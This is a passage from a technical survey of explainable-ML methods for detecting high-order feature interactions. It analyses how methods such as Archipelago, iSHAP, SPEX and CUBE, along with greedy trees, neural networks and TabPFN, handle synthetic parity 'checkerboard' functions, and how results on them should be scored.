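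To find the interacting sites, they averaged the absolute gradient for each site over 1,000 held-out examples and picked the k sites with the highest averages. For k = 3, this worked for every model they tested. For k = 4, the quantum model still predicted with 90 percent accuracy, but on average only 67 percent of the sites picked were correct, compared with a third for random picks. None of the three runs found all four sites.

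Xu and colleagues explain that a four-way signal has little effect on first-order gradients, and they recommend a method that accounts for interactions. Their own results count against this as a general explanation, because the same ranking found all four sites in every run for an ordinary neural network and for a factorization machine, a model built from products of features.

The smooth form of parity shows why a gradient ranking can succeed at any order. Its derivative with respect to an active feature is

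∂f/∂x_i = product of (1 − 2·x_j) over the other active features

At any input made up of zeros and ones, this gradient is +1 or −1 for an active feature and 0 for a spectator. An active feature's gradient averages zero over all such inputs, but its absolute value is always 1, so ranking features by average absolute gradient separates active features from spectators perfectly. On an actual checkerboard, however, every gradient is zero. In a trained model, the ranking depends on the model's slopes at the data points, which can differ between models that make the same predictions.

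As with Shapley values, even a perfect ranking of the features would not show which ones interact with each other. For example, all four features tie in the smooth forms of both XOR(x1, x2) + XOR(x3, x4) and four-way parity, so a ranking cannot distinguish the two functions.

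## Can a method find the interacting group without trying every group?

If 7 of 100 features are active, there are about 16 billion groups of seven to check. On a single checkerboard with an averaged value function, checking a group takes only one coalition value, because v(S) differs from 1/2 only if S contains every active feature. At a thousand groups per second, checking all of them would still take about half a year.

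### Adding features and removing them

On a checkerboard, every coalition of six or fewer features has the value 1/2, so scoring single features or pairs first does not show which ones are worth extending. A method that uses these scores to shorten the search either stops at once or continues at random.

Starting from the full input and removing one feature at a time works much better. The full coalition has a value of 0 or 1. Removing an active feature changes this to 1/2, and removing a spectator changes nothing, so 100 removals identify all seven active features. The background sample can be very small. An active feature is missed only if its value in every background row lies in a cell of the same parity as the input's. With 20 rows, the chance of this is about one in a million, and the whole search takes about 2,000 runs of the function. Once the seven features are known, their 128 coalitions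 give the exact interaction.

Removing many features at once is faster still. If removing half of the features leaves the value unchanged, that half contains no active feature. Repeated halving finds all seven active features using fewer than 60 coalition values.

### First-order and total Sobol indices

Statisticians have long used two measures that correspond to adding and removing a feature. Sobol indices divide the variance of a function among its inputs. For independent inputs, the first-order index of feature i is the share of the variance that x_i explains alone, and the total index is the share that remains unexplained when every feature except x_i is known:

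first-order index = Var( E[f | x_i] ) / Var(f)

total index = E[ Var(f | all features except x_i) ] / Var(f)

The numerator of the first-order index is the average squared change in v from adding x_i to the empty coalition. For the total index, it is the average squared change from removing x_i from the full coalition. On a checkerboard, every first-order index is 0, while the total index is 1 for each active feature and 0 for each spectator.

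A feature's total index is the sum of the variance shares of all effects that include it. Summing the total indices over all features counts an effect of order j j times, so the result is the average order of the effects, weighted by their variance. This average is 4 for four-way parity and 2 for XOR(x1, x2) + XOR(x3, x4), so it distinguishes two functions that can't be distinguished by ranking features by gradient. But XOR(x1, x2) + XOR(x3, x4) and XOR(x1, x3) + XOR(x2, x4) have the same total indices, because the indices don't show which features belong together.

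### Two boards that share a feature

Suppose a function adds two three-way boards, one on features 1, 2 and 3 and the other on features 3, 4 and 5. Both boards have an even number of cells per axis, and the features are independent. The table shows the value that remains after removing one feature at each of two inputs. Both boards return 1 at the first input, while at the second input the first board returns 1 and the second returns 0.

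| Removed | Both boards return 1 | Change | Boards return 1 and 0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | – | 1 | – |
| 1 or 2 | 3/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 or 5 | 3/2 | −1/2 | 3/2 | +1/2 |
| A spectator | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At the first input, the removals identify the five active features but not the two groups. Boards on {1, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 5} would produce the same changes. A single five-way interaction plus a main effect of feature 3 would also produce them, and that function has the same total Sobol indices.

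At the second input, removing feature 3 lowers one board by 1/2 and raises the other by 1/2, so the changes cancel and the feature appears inactive. This happens at half of all inputs, so even finding the active features can require more than one input.

Removing pairs recovers some of the missing information. If removing features 1 and 2 together has the same effect as removing either one, they belong to the same board. The joint effect of a pair from the full set of features N is

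v(N) − v(N without i) − v(N without j) + v(N without i and j)

At the first input, this value is 1/2 for the pair {1, 2} and 0 for {1, 4}. The nonzero pairs form two triangles that meet at feature 3, which suggests the correct groups.

Removing one feature at a time and comparing the changes across many inputs gives similar evidence. Removing feature 1 always produces the same change as removing feature 2, and this change is uncorrelated with the change from removing feature 4 or 5.

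But pairs are not always enough. Writing s1, s2 and s3 for the signs of the features, consider

s1·s2·s3 + s1 + s2 + s3

s1·s2 + s1·s3 + s2·s3

At an input where all the signs are +1, removing any one feature changes the output of both functions by −2, and every pair of features has a joint effect of 1. Only removing all three features, or adding them one at a time, distinguishes the two functions.

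Once the active features are known, a program can evaluate all of their coalitions. The two boards above have 32 coalitions, but a model of 100 features containing ten separate seven-way boards would have 70 active features and 2^70 coalitions.

### Joining pairs into groups

*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) introduced Archipelago, which looks for interacting pairs of features and joins pairs that share a feature. For each pair, it calculates the joint effect twice, once with all other features at their input values and once with all of them at the values of a single baseline. The pair's score is the average of the two squared effects. With 100 features, this takes about 10,000 model runs.

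Tsang and colleagues did not test parity above order two, but the result follows from their formula. With a single baseline, any two active features of a parity function have a joint effect of +2 or −2 if the input and the baseline have opposite parities on both. The squared effect is 4 either way, and 0 for any pair that includes a spectator. Squaring keeps the positive and negative effects from cancelling, as they do in the pairwise n-Shapley values of a three-way board. Archipelago then joins the active pairs into one group, which is correct for any k.

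This is surprising, because parity violates one of the method's assumptions. Tsang and colleagues justify using only two contexts by assuming that no high-order interaction depends on a mixture of input and baseline values, but in a parity function every mixture matters. Archipelago still finds the pairs because their joint effects have the same size in every context.

The method has three weaknesses on checkerboards:

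- Like other methods with a single baseline, it misses any active feature on which the input and the baseline have the same parity.
- Archipelago reports only groups that do not overlap, so it would combine the two boards on {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5} into one group of five.
- Its score for a finished group is the change in output when the whole group moves from the baseline to the input. With an even number of active features, this change is zero, so the method would find the group and then report that it has no effect.

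In the published tests, Archipelago ranked the interacting pairs perfectly on four functions of 40 features. One was a sum of pairwise products, which most of the other methods also solved. The other three contained AND-type interactions of up to 20 features, where the other methods did barely better than chance. Averaging over random contexts detects a 20-way AND poorly, because a random context almost never satisfies the 18 conditions outside the pair being tested. Tsang and colleagues chose these functions to suit the two contexts that their method examines, so the results provide little evidence about interactions that depend on other contexts.

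### Ruling out pairs before searching

*Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken, 2024) narrows the search by testing pairs of features. Its method, iSHAP, divides the features into groups that do not overlap. It first estimates the average joint effect of each pair over random coalitions of the other features, then uses a t-test to decide whether this average differs from zero. Two features may share a group only if a chain of significant pairs connects them.

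With an averaged value function, two active features on a k-way board have a nonzero joint effect only if the random coalition contains the other k − 2 active features. If each feature is included with probability 1/2, this happens in one of every 2^(k − 2) coalitions. The nonzero effects at a given input all have the same sign, so they do not average to zero. A test at the 5 percent level needs about four such coalitions, which means drawing roughly 130 random coalitions for k = 7 and 1,000 for k = 10. The pairwise test can therefore detect a pure interaction, but the number of coalitions it needs doubles with each additional active feature.

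With three or more active features and a single baseline, joint effects of +2 and −2 would be equally common. Their average would be zero, so the test would wrongly rule out every pair. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this kind of risk for pairs whose average effect is zero.

After testing the pairs, iSHAP looks for the partition that minimizes

( f(x) − sum of v over the groups )² + λ · (number of pairs within groups)

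Here v is measured relative to the average output, and λ controls the penalty for large groups. On a single board, grouping all k active features reduces the squared error from 1/4 to 0 but adds a penalty of λ·k(k − 1)/2. An exact search therefore finds the group if λ is below 1/(2k(k − 1)), which is 1/12 for k = 3 and 1/84 for k = 7.

The faster, greedy version starts with single features and repeatedly merges the two groups that improve the objective most. On a three-way board, merging any two features leaves the error unchanged and increases the penalty. If the search stops when no merge helps, it never reaches the group of three, even though the t-test has correctly connected all three features. Xu and colleagues found that the greedy version did almost as well as the exact one on their synthetic functions, but it probably would not on checkerboards above order two.

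The exact version also fails to recover the two overlapping boards. When both return 1, small values of λ produce one group of five features, and larger values produce only one of the two boards. No value produces both, because each feature can belong to only one group. When one board returns 1 and the other 0, the output equals its average, so leaving all features separate gives zero error and iSHAP reports no interactions. The same would happen if the boards shared no features.

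### Adding features in random orders

Adding features can reveal a pure interaction if the process continues until every feature is present. In *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions*, Shamail and McWhite (2025) add features to a model in many random orders and record how much each addition reduces the prediction error. For each pair, they plot the two features' contributions against each other and summarize the pattern in an L-score, where −1 means synergy, 0 means independence and +1 means redundancy.

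They tested one three-way interaction, the product x1·x2·x3. When the features were added one at a time, the error fell substantially only with the third, and every pair had an L-score of about −0.7. They conclude that consistent pair scores reveal higher-order interactions without a separate score for larger groups.

If the model learned a checkerboard perfectly, the pattern would be even clearer. The error would stay the same until the last active feature was added, then drop to zero. In any pair of active features, only the later one could contribute, so the L-score would be −1 for any k. But the method requires models trained on subsets of the features, and whether a model can learn a checkerboard is a separate problem.

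The L-score can also miss pairwise interactions. In the function s1·s2 + s1·s3 + s2·s3 with fair signs, the first feature added explains nothing, the second explains one term and the third explains the remaining two. For the pair {1, 2}, when feature 1 is added before feature 2, the possible contributions are (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2), in units of one term's variance. The main direction of these three points is diagonal, which the formula scores as zero. All three interacting pairs would therefore appear independent.

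### The Walsh-Fourier transform

The methods above all rely on pairs. SPEX, which Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, developed for inputs with up to about 1,000 features, searches for whole groups instead. It writes the value function as a sum of parity functions:

v(S) = Σ over all groups T of (−1)^|S ∩ T| · F(T)

The factor (−1)^|S ∩ T| is +1 if the coalition S contains an even number of the features in T, and −1 if it contains an odd number. The coefficients are

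F(T) = (1/2^d) · Σ over all coalitions S of (−1)^|S ∩ T| · v(S)

The Walsh-Fourier transform converts the 2^d coalition values into 2^d Fourier coefficients. Like the Möbius coefficients, these can be converted back into the coalition values, so no information is lost. Kang and colleagues prefer Fourier coefficients because small errors in the coalition values stay small in them, whereas the alternating sums used to calculate Möbius coefficients amplify those errors.

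The transform applies to coalitions, not to the original inputs, so a checkerboard's coefficients depend on how the value function removes features. The table shows a three-way checkerboard at an input where the output is 1. The single baseline has output 0, and each active feature has the opposite parity there from its parity in the input.

| Group | F with a single baseline | F with averaged values |
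|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 1/2 | 9/16 |
| Each active feature | 0 | −1/16 |
| Each active pair | 0 | 1/16 |
| The active triple | −1/2 | −1/16 |

With a single baseline, the value function is a parity function, so it has only one nonzero Fourier coefficient besides the constant. With averaged values, it is an AND of the three active features, which has a nonzero Fourier coefficient for every subset of them. The Möbius coefficients follow the opposite pattern, with one interaction for averaged values and effects of every order for a single baseline.

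### How SPEX finds a group

Kang and colleagues assume that only a few Fourier coefficients are large. SPEX uses this to identify them from a small, carefully chosen set of coalitions:

1. It draws eight random coalitions and combines them with XOR in every possible way, which gives 256 coalitions. It runs the model on each of these.
2. It applies a small Fourier transform to the 256 outputs. Each result is a bin containing the sum of many coefficients. Two groups share a bin if, for each of the eight random coalitions, their overlaps with it are both even or both odd. Two different groups do so with a probability of only 1/256, so most of the large coefficients end up in separate bins.
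3. It repeats the 256 runs with some features flipped, which means adding them to the coalitions that lack them and removing them from the others. A group's coefficient changes sign if the group contains an odd number of the flipped features.
4. It uses these sign changes to work out which group is in each bin, subtracts that group's coefficient from the other bins and looks for further groups.

Suppose a bin contains only the coefficient of {1, 2, 3}. Flipping feature 1 reverses the coefficient's sign, and flipping feature 4 leaves it unchanged. Flipping each of 100 features one at a time would therefore identify the group. SPEX needs only about 33 flip patterns because it chooses them with an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals. It repeats the procedure with three sets of random coalitions, for a total of about 25,000 model runs with 100 features.

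SPEX flips a feature to see whether a coefficient changes sign, which is similar to removing a feature to see whether the output changes. But SPEX runs this test separately in each bin, so it can distinguish groups that share a feature. With a single baseline, the boards on {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5} each have one large coefficient, and the two coefficients almost always fall into different bins.

Parity with a single baseline is close to an ideal case for SPEX, except that the standard settings limit the order of the interaction. The code is guaranteed to identify a group if the group's size plus the number of misread signs is at most five, so a seven-way parity function is outside the guarantee. Raising the limit to seven would increase the number of model runs by about 40 percent, but the total would still be far below 16 billion.

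Averaged values make the problem harder because they give a seven-way board 128 Fourier coefficients of size 1/256 and a ten-way board 1,024 of size 1/2,048. With 256 bins, only 2 percent of the ten-way board's coefficients would be alone in a bin, so SPEX would probably fail without more bins. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail if the coefficients are not sparse. Their experiments apply SPEX to language and vision models, so these predictions for checkerboards are based on how the algorithm works, not on a test.

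### What ProxySPEX assumes

ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX, but it also assumes that large high-order Fourier coefficients come with large coefficients for their subsets. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (*ProxySPEX*, 2025) observed that this hierarchy usually holds in language models and designed the method to exploit it.

ProxySPEX runs the model on random coalitions and fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. Gradient boosting builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. A decision tree has a simple exact Fourier transform, so ProxySPEX can read the coefficients from the fitted trees without running the original model again. It keeps the largest coefficients, about 200 in the examples, and may re-estimate them by regression.

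At each step, a tree splits on the single feature whose presence or absence best separates the outputs. If a high-order interaction comes with lower-order effects, the first splits can follow these effects and later splits can add the interaction's remaining features. If the value function is pure parity, no first split separates the outputs, so the split criterion does not favor active features over spectators. Re-estimating the coefficients does not solve this, because the regression includes only groups that the trees have already found.

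Butler and colleagues tested this weakness on a synthetic value function built from ten parity functions, each with a random weight and five randomly chosen features. For comparison, they built a second, hierarchical function that also included all the subsets of each group. Boosted trees fitted the hierarchical function much better than linear regression, random forests or neural networks did, but performed poorly on the pure parities. Butler and colleagues list non-hierarchical interactions as a limitation of the method.

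That test does not cover a checkerboard with averaged values. Averaging turns a pure interaction into an AND over coalitions, whose Fourier coefficients are perfectly hierarchical (see the table of Fourier coefficients). A tree can then learn something from its first split, because coalitions that contain an active feature have a slightly different average value from those that lack it. Whether ProxySPEX can find the group depends on how many sampled coalitions contain all the active features.

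With 100 features, the largest sample size in the main experiments corresponds to about 5,300 coalitions. On a seven-way board, about 42 of these would contain all seven active features, which may be enough for the trees to find them, but on a ten-way board only about five would contain all ten. The trees also need enough depth, because a tree with at most five splits along any path cannot represent an effect of order six or higher. Butler and colleagues try maximum depths of three and five, as well as unlimited depth. Nobody has reported running ProxySPEX on averaged checkerboards, so these expectations about its performance are untested.

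### Balanced designs that only estimate pairs

A search that evaluates too few coalitions can also mistake a high-order interaction for a pairwise one. Kim, Choi and colleagues introduced CUBE in a paper of the same name (posted in 2025, revised in 2026). The method arranges the evaluations so that many of these errors cancel exactly. It estimates only main effects and pairwise interactions, so it cannot identify a larger group. Its treatment of high-order parity is still useful because the researchers calculated exactly which false pairs can appear.

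CUBE gives each feature two values, such as its values in the input and a baseline, and codes them as +1 and −1. It evaluates each combination together with its reverse, in which every sign is flipped. Flipping every sign reverses an odd-order effect but leaves a pairwise product unchanged, so odd-order effects cancel from every pair estimate. If the two values of each active feature have opposite cell parities, every pair scores exactly zero on a three-way, five-way or seven-way board.

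Effects of even order do not always cancel. In a small design, the product of four signs may equal the product of two others in every evaluation, so the estimator cannot separate the corresponding effects. CUBE assigns features to the columns of the design at random, so chance determines which effects are confused. It also reverses all the signs in randomly chosen columns, which makes these errors average to zero over repeated designs, but a single design can still give a wrong answer.

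Kim and colleagues compared two functions of 12 features that had the same main effects, pairwise effects and distribution of outputs. The first contained a four-way parity term on features {1, 2, 3, 4}, and the second contained one on {1, 3, 4, 5}. With 64 evaluations, the estimate for the pair {1, 2} was always exact for the first function. For the second, it had a mean squared error of about 1/29, as the theory predicts.

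The same formulas describe a four-way board with eight spectators. CUBE gives all six pairs of active features a score of exactly zero, which is correct for this decomposition. The other 60 pairs each contain at least one spectator, but in a design with 64 evaluations, about two of them on average would receive a coefficient as large as that of the four-way interaction. A search for a bigger group that started from the highest-scoring pairs would therefore start with the wrong features.

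## Can a model learn a checkerboard well enough to be explained?

An explanation method can be applied to the checkerboard function itself or to a model trained on data from it. If the model has not learned the function, the correct explanations differ. Suppose a model trained on a seven-way board returns 1/2 for every input. Every coalition then has the value 1/2, and every group of features has a Möbius coefficient of zero. An explanation without interactions is correct for this model, but it would fail a benchmark that compares explanations with the board.

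Checkerboards make this mismatch likely because they have no lower-order effects, which standard training methods rely on to find the features that matter. The lack of these effects also makes checkerboards a clean test.

### Why greedy trees get no signal

Most software builds decision trees greedily, picking at each step the feature and threshold that most reduce the variance of the output. The rows that reach a given point in the tree lie in a box, which limits each feature to an interval. Let m_j be the average sign of active feature j within its interval. If a split on x1 sends a fraction p of the rows to one side, where the sign of x1 averages a, and the rest to the other side, where it averages b, the expected reduction in variance is

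gain = 1/4 · p(1 − p)(a − b)² · (m2·m3·…·mk)²

Before the first split, every m_j is zero on an even board, so splitting on any feature at any threshold has zero expected gain. Splitting on x1 still has zero expected gain until earlier splits have unbalanced the signs of all the other active features. Some splits leave a feature's sign balanced. With four cells per axis, cutting x2 at 1/2 leaves one even and one odd cell on each side, so the sign of x2 still averages zero.

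Even after a tree makes the right splits, the signal for the next one is faint. On a seven-way board, if the tree has restricted six active features to intervals where each feature's sign averages 1/2, splitting on the seventh removes less than 1/4,096 of the variance.

In a real dataset, random imbalances give every feature a small apparent gain, so the tree splits first on whichever feature looks best. If there are only two or three features, it soon splits on the active ones by chance, but it rarely does when there are many inactive features.

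Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, proved this for d fair, independent bits. For XOR of two of the bits and a training set of n rows, the probability that the path to a given input ever splits on an active feature is at most

2(log2 n + 2) / (d − 1)

With 100 features and 10,000 rows, this is 31 percent, so a greedy tree leaves at least 69 percent of the variance unexplained on average. With 7 million rows, the bound is still 50 percent. A random forest, which averages many randomized trees, has the same problem, but its bound is weaker, with at least 38 percent unexplained at 10,000 rows. With eight features and a few thousand rows, the formula exceeds 1 and gives no useful bound.

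A small tree can represent XOR exactly, so the problem is the greedy search. Tan and colleagues showed that the number of rows required for the best-fitting tree grows only with the logarithm of d, but finding that tree is computationally infeasible.

They also determined almost exactly which functions greedy trees can learn from that few rows. When the function is written as a sum of products of signs, it must be possible to order the terms so that each adds at most one new feature. The function s1 + s2 + s1·s2·s3 meets this condition because the three-way term adds only s3. A checkerboard fails it because its single term adds all k features at once.

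A weak main effect can be enough to guide the tree. For α·s1 + s2 + s1·s2·s3, the lower bound on the number of rows needed grows in proportion to 1/α² as α shrinks, until it reaches the exponential limit. An odd number of cells and biased data both create lower-order effects, so either could make a board easier for trees to learn.

#### Cells and rows

Neighbouring cells have opposite outputs, so a single tree needs at least one leaf per cell to represent a checkerboard exactly. The number of cells quickly exceeds the size of any dataset:

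| Cells per axis | k = 3 | k = 7 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 128 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 64 | 16,384 | 1,048,576 |
| 100 | 1 million | 100 trillion | 10²⁰ |

With four cells per axis and k = 7, a training set of 10,000 rows leaves 54 percent of the cells empty. A model that memorized the output of every occupied cell and guessed elsewhere would be right 73 percent of the time. Covering 95 percent of the cells takes about 49,000 rows. In their experiments with 100 cells per axis, Bordt and von Luxburg ran the explanation method on the function itself, which avoided this problem.

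Boosted trees can't represent an interaction among more features than the number of splits allowed on one path through a tree. XGBoost, a popular boosting library, allows six by default, so with that setting its best possible fit to a seven-way checkerboard, under squared error or the usual classification loss, is to predict 1/2 everywhere.

Blum, Hiabu and colleagues (2024, *Hidden Variables unseen by Random Forests*) found in simulations that simple changes to how a random forest splits the data improved its fit when pure interactions were important.

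### A correct model with a misleading importance score

Greedy splitting can also distort the explanation of a perfect model. In *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020), Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen trained XGBoost on 10,000 rows of XOR with two fair bits and no spectators. The model classified the validation data perfectly, but XGBoost's built-in importance score, which credits each feature with the improvement from its splits, was about 1 for one feature and 0 for the other.

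This result follows from the gain formula. The first split barely reduces the variance, whichever feature it uses, and the second removes the rest. Almost all of the score therefore goes to the feature the tree uses second, although both features play the same role in the function.

SHAP gave each feature a score of 3.19. If these scores are in log-odds, the usual scale for explaining XGBoost classifiers, their sum corresponds to a predicted probability of 99.8 percent. The model had clearly learned XOR, so the lopsided importance score was a failure of the scoring rule.

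### Why gradient training finds parity hard

Neural networks don't have to choose one feature at a time, but gradient training has a related difficulty. The standard argument uses *statistical queries*, a model of learning that the computer scientist Michael Kearns published in 1998. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, apply it to a parity function of k bits among n:

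1. With 100 features, of which seven are active, there are 16 billion possible parity functions.
2. Any two of these functions agree on exactly half of all inputs. A guess with six of the seven features right therefore predicts no better than a guess with none right.
3. A statistical query asks for the average of some quantity over the data, such as how often x1 matches the output. The answer may be off by up to a tolerance τ.
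4. Because the parity functions are uncorrelated with each other, any one query can be noticeably correlated with at most about 1/τ² of them. For all the others, the learner may get the same answer as if the outputs were coin flips.
5. Each query therefore rules out at most about 1/τ² candidates, and the number of queries times 1/τ² must be roughly as large as the number of candidates.

Gradient descent fits this description because it adjusts each weight using an average over a batch of rows. With B rows, the average has an error of about 1/√B, so 1/τ² is about B. The gradient of each weight counts as one query. The total computation (weights times rows times steps) therefore cannot be much less than the work of trying every group.

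#### Learning parity with noise

The data contain enough information to identify the active features. Picking one of 16 billion candidates takes only about 34 bits, and each row supplies at most one. If there is no noise, a program can also find the features quickly, because each row is an equation in arithmetic modulo 2 and Gaussian elimination needs slightly more than 100 such equations to solve for them. Gaussian elimination is not a statistical-query method, because it works with individual rows instead of averages.

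This method fails when the data is noisy. If 10 percent of the outputs are flipped at random, a sum of 50 equations is right almost exactly half the time, so it is useless. Researchers believe that the number of steps needed to learn sparse parity with noise grows like n raised to a power proportional to k, even when the noise is very low. No one has proved this, but several cryptographic schemes depend on it.

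These results concern learning from random rows. An explanation method can instead run a trained model on any input, and changing one feature at a time is enough to find the active features of a checkerboard. The difficulty of learning parity is therefore not evidence that a trained model is difficult to explain.

### What happens during training

Barak and colleagues also trained networks on parity functions of k = 2, 3 or 4 bits among n = 10, 20 or 30. They tested fifteen main configurations, including ordinary two-layer networks, with many batch sizes and starting distributions. In every combination, with at least one learning rate, at least 5 of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy on 8,192 test rows within 100,000 steps. The number of steps needed grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k.

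For most configurations, accuracy stayed near 50 percent for a long time and then rose suddenly. Evidence suggests that the network was making progress during this plateau, although the pattern looks like random search. None of a million repeated runs succeeded early by luck, and training time depended more on the network's starting weights than on the order of the data. The weights were moving in a useful direction during the plateau.

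The first gradient already contains a little information about which features are active. For an active feature, it measures how strongly a neuron's on-off pattern correlates with the product of the other k − 1 active signs. For a spectator, the product has k + 1 signs, and the correlation is typically smaller. The researchers proved that for one simple starting point, the difference is at least proportional to n^(−(k − 1)/2), where n is the number of features. With 100 features and k = 7, this is about one in a million, ignoring constants, so reliably detecting it in an average would take around a trillion rows.

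A model whose training stopped on the plateau would have no seven-way interaction to explain, even though its weights had begun to favour the active features. Training accuracy can also be misleading, because on small fixed datasets Barak and colleagues often saw networks fit every training row long before they could predict new ones, a pattern known as grokking.

The statistical-query argument shows only that, for any given algorithm, *some* parity function is hard to learn, whereas a benchmark usually fixes the active features in advance. If the starting weights treat all features alike and parity is hard to learn on average over all groups of seven features, it is hard for each group. That reasoning doesn't help when every feature is active, because there is only one possible group. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) closed this gap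 for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, proving that training them with a slightly noisy form of gradient descent fails for any fixed parity function above a minimum size. This doesn't contradict Barak and colleagues' results, because the parities their networks learned were small.

At low orders, networks can learn from far fewer rows than greedy trees. Tan and colleagues cite proofs that suitably trained two-layer networks learn XOR from a number of rows roughly proportional to d, the number of features, and k-way parity from roughly d^(k − 1), while greedy trees need an exponential number. With 100 features, d^(k − 1) is 10,000 for k = 3 and a trillion for k = 7.

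### Models that learn from a table without training

TabPFN is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained on large numbers of synthetic tables. Given a new table as context, it predicts the missing outputs without changing its weights, so the proofs about gradient training do not apply to how it learns a new table.

In *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?*, McCarter (2025) tested version 2 of TabPFN on the parity of 3 to 10 bits. TabPFN predicted each row of the full truth table after being given some or all of the other rows. With ten bits and 127 of the 1,023 other rows, averaging several of TabPFN's predictions gave more than 99 percent accuracy.

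Copying the outputs of similar rows can't explain this, because any two rows that differ in one bit have opposite outputs. Reversing the output of a row that differs in one bit would work, but if the 127 rows are a random sample, about 27 percent of test rows have no such neighbour in the context. TabPFN must have learned some broader regularity.

The test is still much easier than a checkerboard with spectators (bits that don't affect the output), since every bit is active. The output depends only on how many bits are 1, and with ten bits there are only 11 possible counts. A model could learn the answer for each count without working out which features matter. If only seven of 100 bits were active, the total count would be almost no help in predicting the output.

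Checkerboards with many cells may be harder still. In tests with a single input, McCarter found no evidence that the first version of TabPFN could detect periodic patterns, and its predictions moved towards 50 percent as the number of cycles increased. Version 2 did worse overall than the first version on his one-dimensional tests. The parity result may not carry over to newer versions. According to *Closing the Context Gap* (2026), TabPFN-3 went back to representing each row as a single unit, whereas version 2 had processed each feature of each row separately.

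### Running the same test on the function and the model

Oh's comparison of synthetic functions with models fitted to them included one function with XOR:

XOR(x1, x2) + 0.5·x3

The data had eight independent inputs, uniform between 0 and 1, and 3,000 training rows with a little noise. If each input of the XOR switches at 1/2, the board has only four cells, with about 750 training rows per cell. Having few irrelevant inputs also makes the board easy for trees to learn.

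The table gives precision. For a function with k truly interacting pairs, this is the share of the k top-ranked pairs that truly interact. The values are averaged over the seven functions that contain interactions, so they are not specific to XOR. The methods in the first two rows rank the pairs separately for each input. The third row is for Friedman's H-statistic, which gives one ranking for the whole dataset. It measures how much of the variation in a pair's average effect the two features' separate effects do not explain.

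| Method | True function | Random forest | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-Shapley values of order 2 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Oh's method | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| H-statistic | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.15 |

All three methods were nearly perfect on the true functions, so testing only on those would not have distinguished them. The H-statistic probably did so badly on two of the models because it is a ratio. Two irrelevant features have tiny average effects in a fitted model, but most of that small variation can look like an interaction.

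Averaging the scores over inputs removed the errors of the first two methods. Both then ranked the true pairs first for every function, including XOR, and for every model. The models must therefore have learned at least part of the XOR interaction.

Oh does not report these models' accuracy on new data, so it is unclear how much they learned. When both inputs switch at 1/2, the XOR accounts for about 92 percent of the function's variance, so a model that missed it could explain at most 8 percent. One accuracy figure per model would have shown whether the errors on individual inputs came with a poor overall fit.

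### Checking accuracy before scoring an explanation

Researchers who train a model for this test should measure its accuracy on rows held out from training before they score any explanation. On an even board with uniform inputs, guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. With 1,000 held-out rows, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so a model that has learned nothing could easily score 52 percent.

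If the features are independent, replacing some values of a random input with values from a random background row produces a row with the same distribution as the data. Held-out accuracy therefore also measures how well the model performs on the mixed rows that an interventional explanation uses. This is not true if the features are dependent or if the explanation uses a single baseline instead of random background rows.

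Accuracy also determines how large an interaction the explanation should report. If a classifier returns 0 or 1 and is right on a fraction a of inputs, its k-way effect averages (2a − 1)/2 in the board's direction, compared with 1/2 for the board itself. If it returns 0 and 1 equally often, the part of its output that matches the board's interaction accounts for a fraction (2a − 1)² of the output's variance.

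| Held-out accuracy | Average k-way effect | Share of variance that matches the board |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 60% | 0.10 | 4% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 25% |
| 90% | 0.40 | 64% |
| 99% | 0.49 | 96% |

At 90 percent accuracy, more than a third of the classifier's variance comes from its mistakes. Some of that variance may consist of lower-order effects or effects of spectator features, and a method that reports these effects is describing the model correctly.

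The check should compare the model's predictions with the function's exact output, not with noisy labels. Otherwise even a perfect model can appear inaccurate, as it would have on the noisy genetic data of Xu, Li and colleagues.

A model that fails the check can still be useful for testing an explanation method if it has few features. With ten features, a researcher can evaluate the model on all 1,024 coalitions, calculate its Möbius coefficients and score the explanation against those instead of the checkerboard's.

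## How does the checkerboard compare with other synthetic tests, and how should results be scored?

The idea of hiding a signal in a combination of inputs predates SHAP. It comes from feature selection, in which a program chooses which columns of a dataset to keep. A program that judges each column separately discards both inputs of XOR.

### Precursors in feature selection and genetics

RELIEF, an algorithm from 1992, gets around this by comparing neighbouring rows. It picks a random row, then finds the closest row with the same output and the closest row with a different output. A feature gains points if its value changes between the row and its different-output neighbour, and loses points if it changes between the row and its same-output neighbour. Given plenty of XOR data without spectators, the same-output neighbour is an exact copy and the different-output neighbour differs in one bit,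 so both bits gain points. *Estimating Attributes* (Kononenko, 1994) analysed how well RELIEF scores features with and without dependencies between them, and extended it to noisy, incomplete and multi-class data. The best-known extension is ReliefF. Spectators weaken these methods because they affect which rows count as close.

Madelon, an artificial dataset from a 2003 feature selection challenge, resembles a five-way checkerboard. Its points form 32 clusters at the corners of a five-dimensional cube, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Madelon* (2008), and each cluster has a random label. Another 15 features are linear combinations of the five coordinates, and R Documentation's *An artificial dataset called MADELON* lists 480 more with no predictive power.

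Madelon's labels are random, however, rather than set by parity. If we ignore the spread within clusters, each of the 31 groups of coordinates has the same expected share of the variance. On average, main effects then account for 16 percent, pairs and triples for 32 percent each, and the five-way interaction for only 3 percent, so a method can do well on Madelon without detecting that interaction. Madelon also has no single correct group, because the linear combinations can replace the original coordinates.

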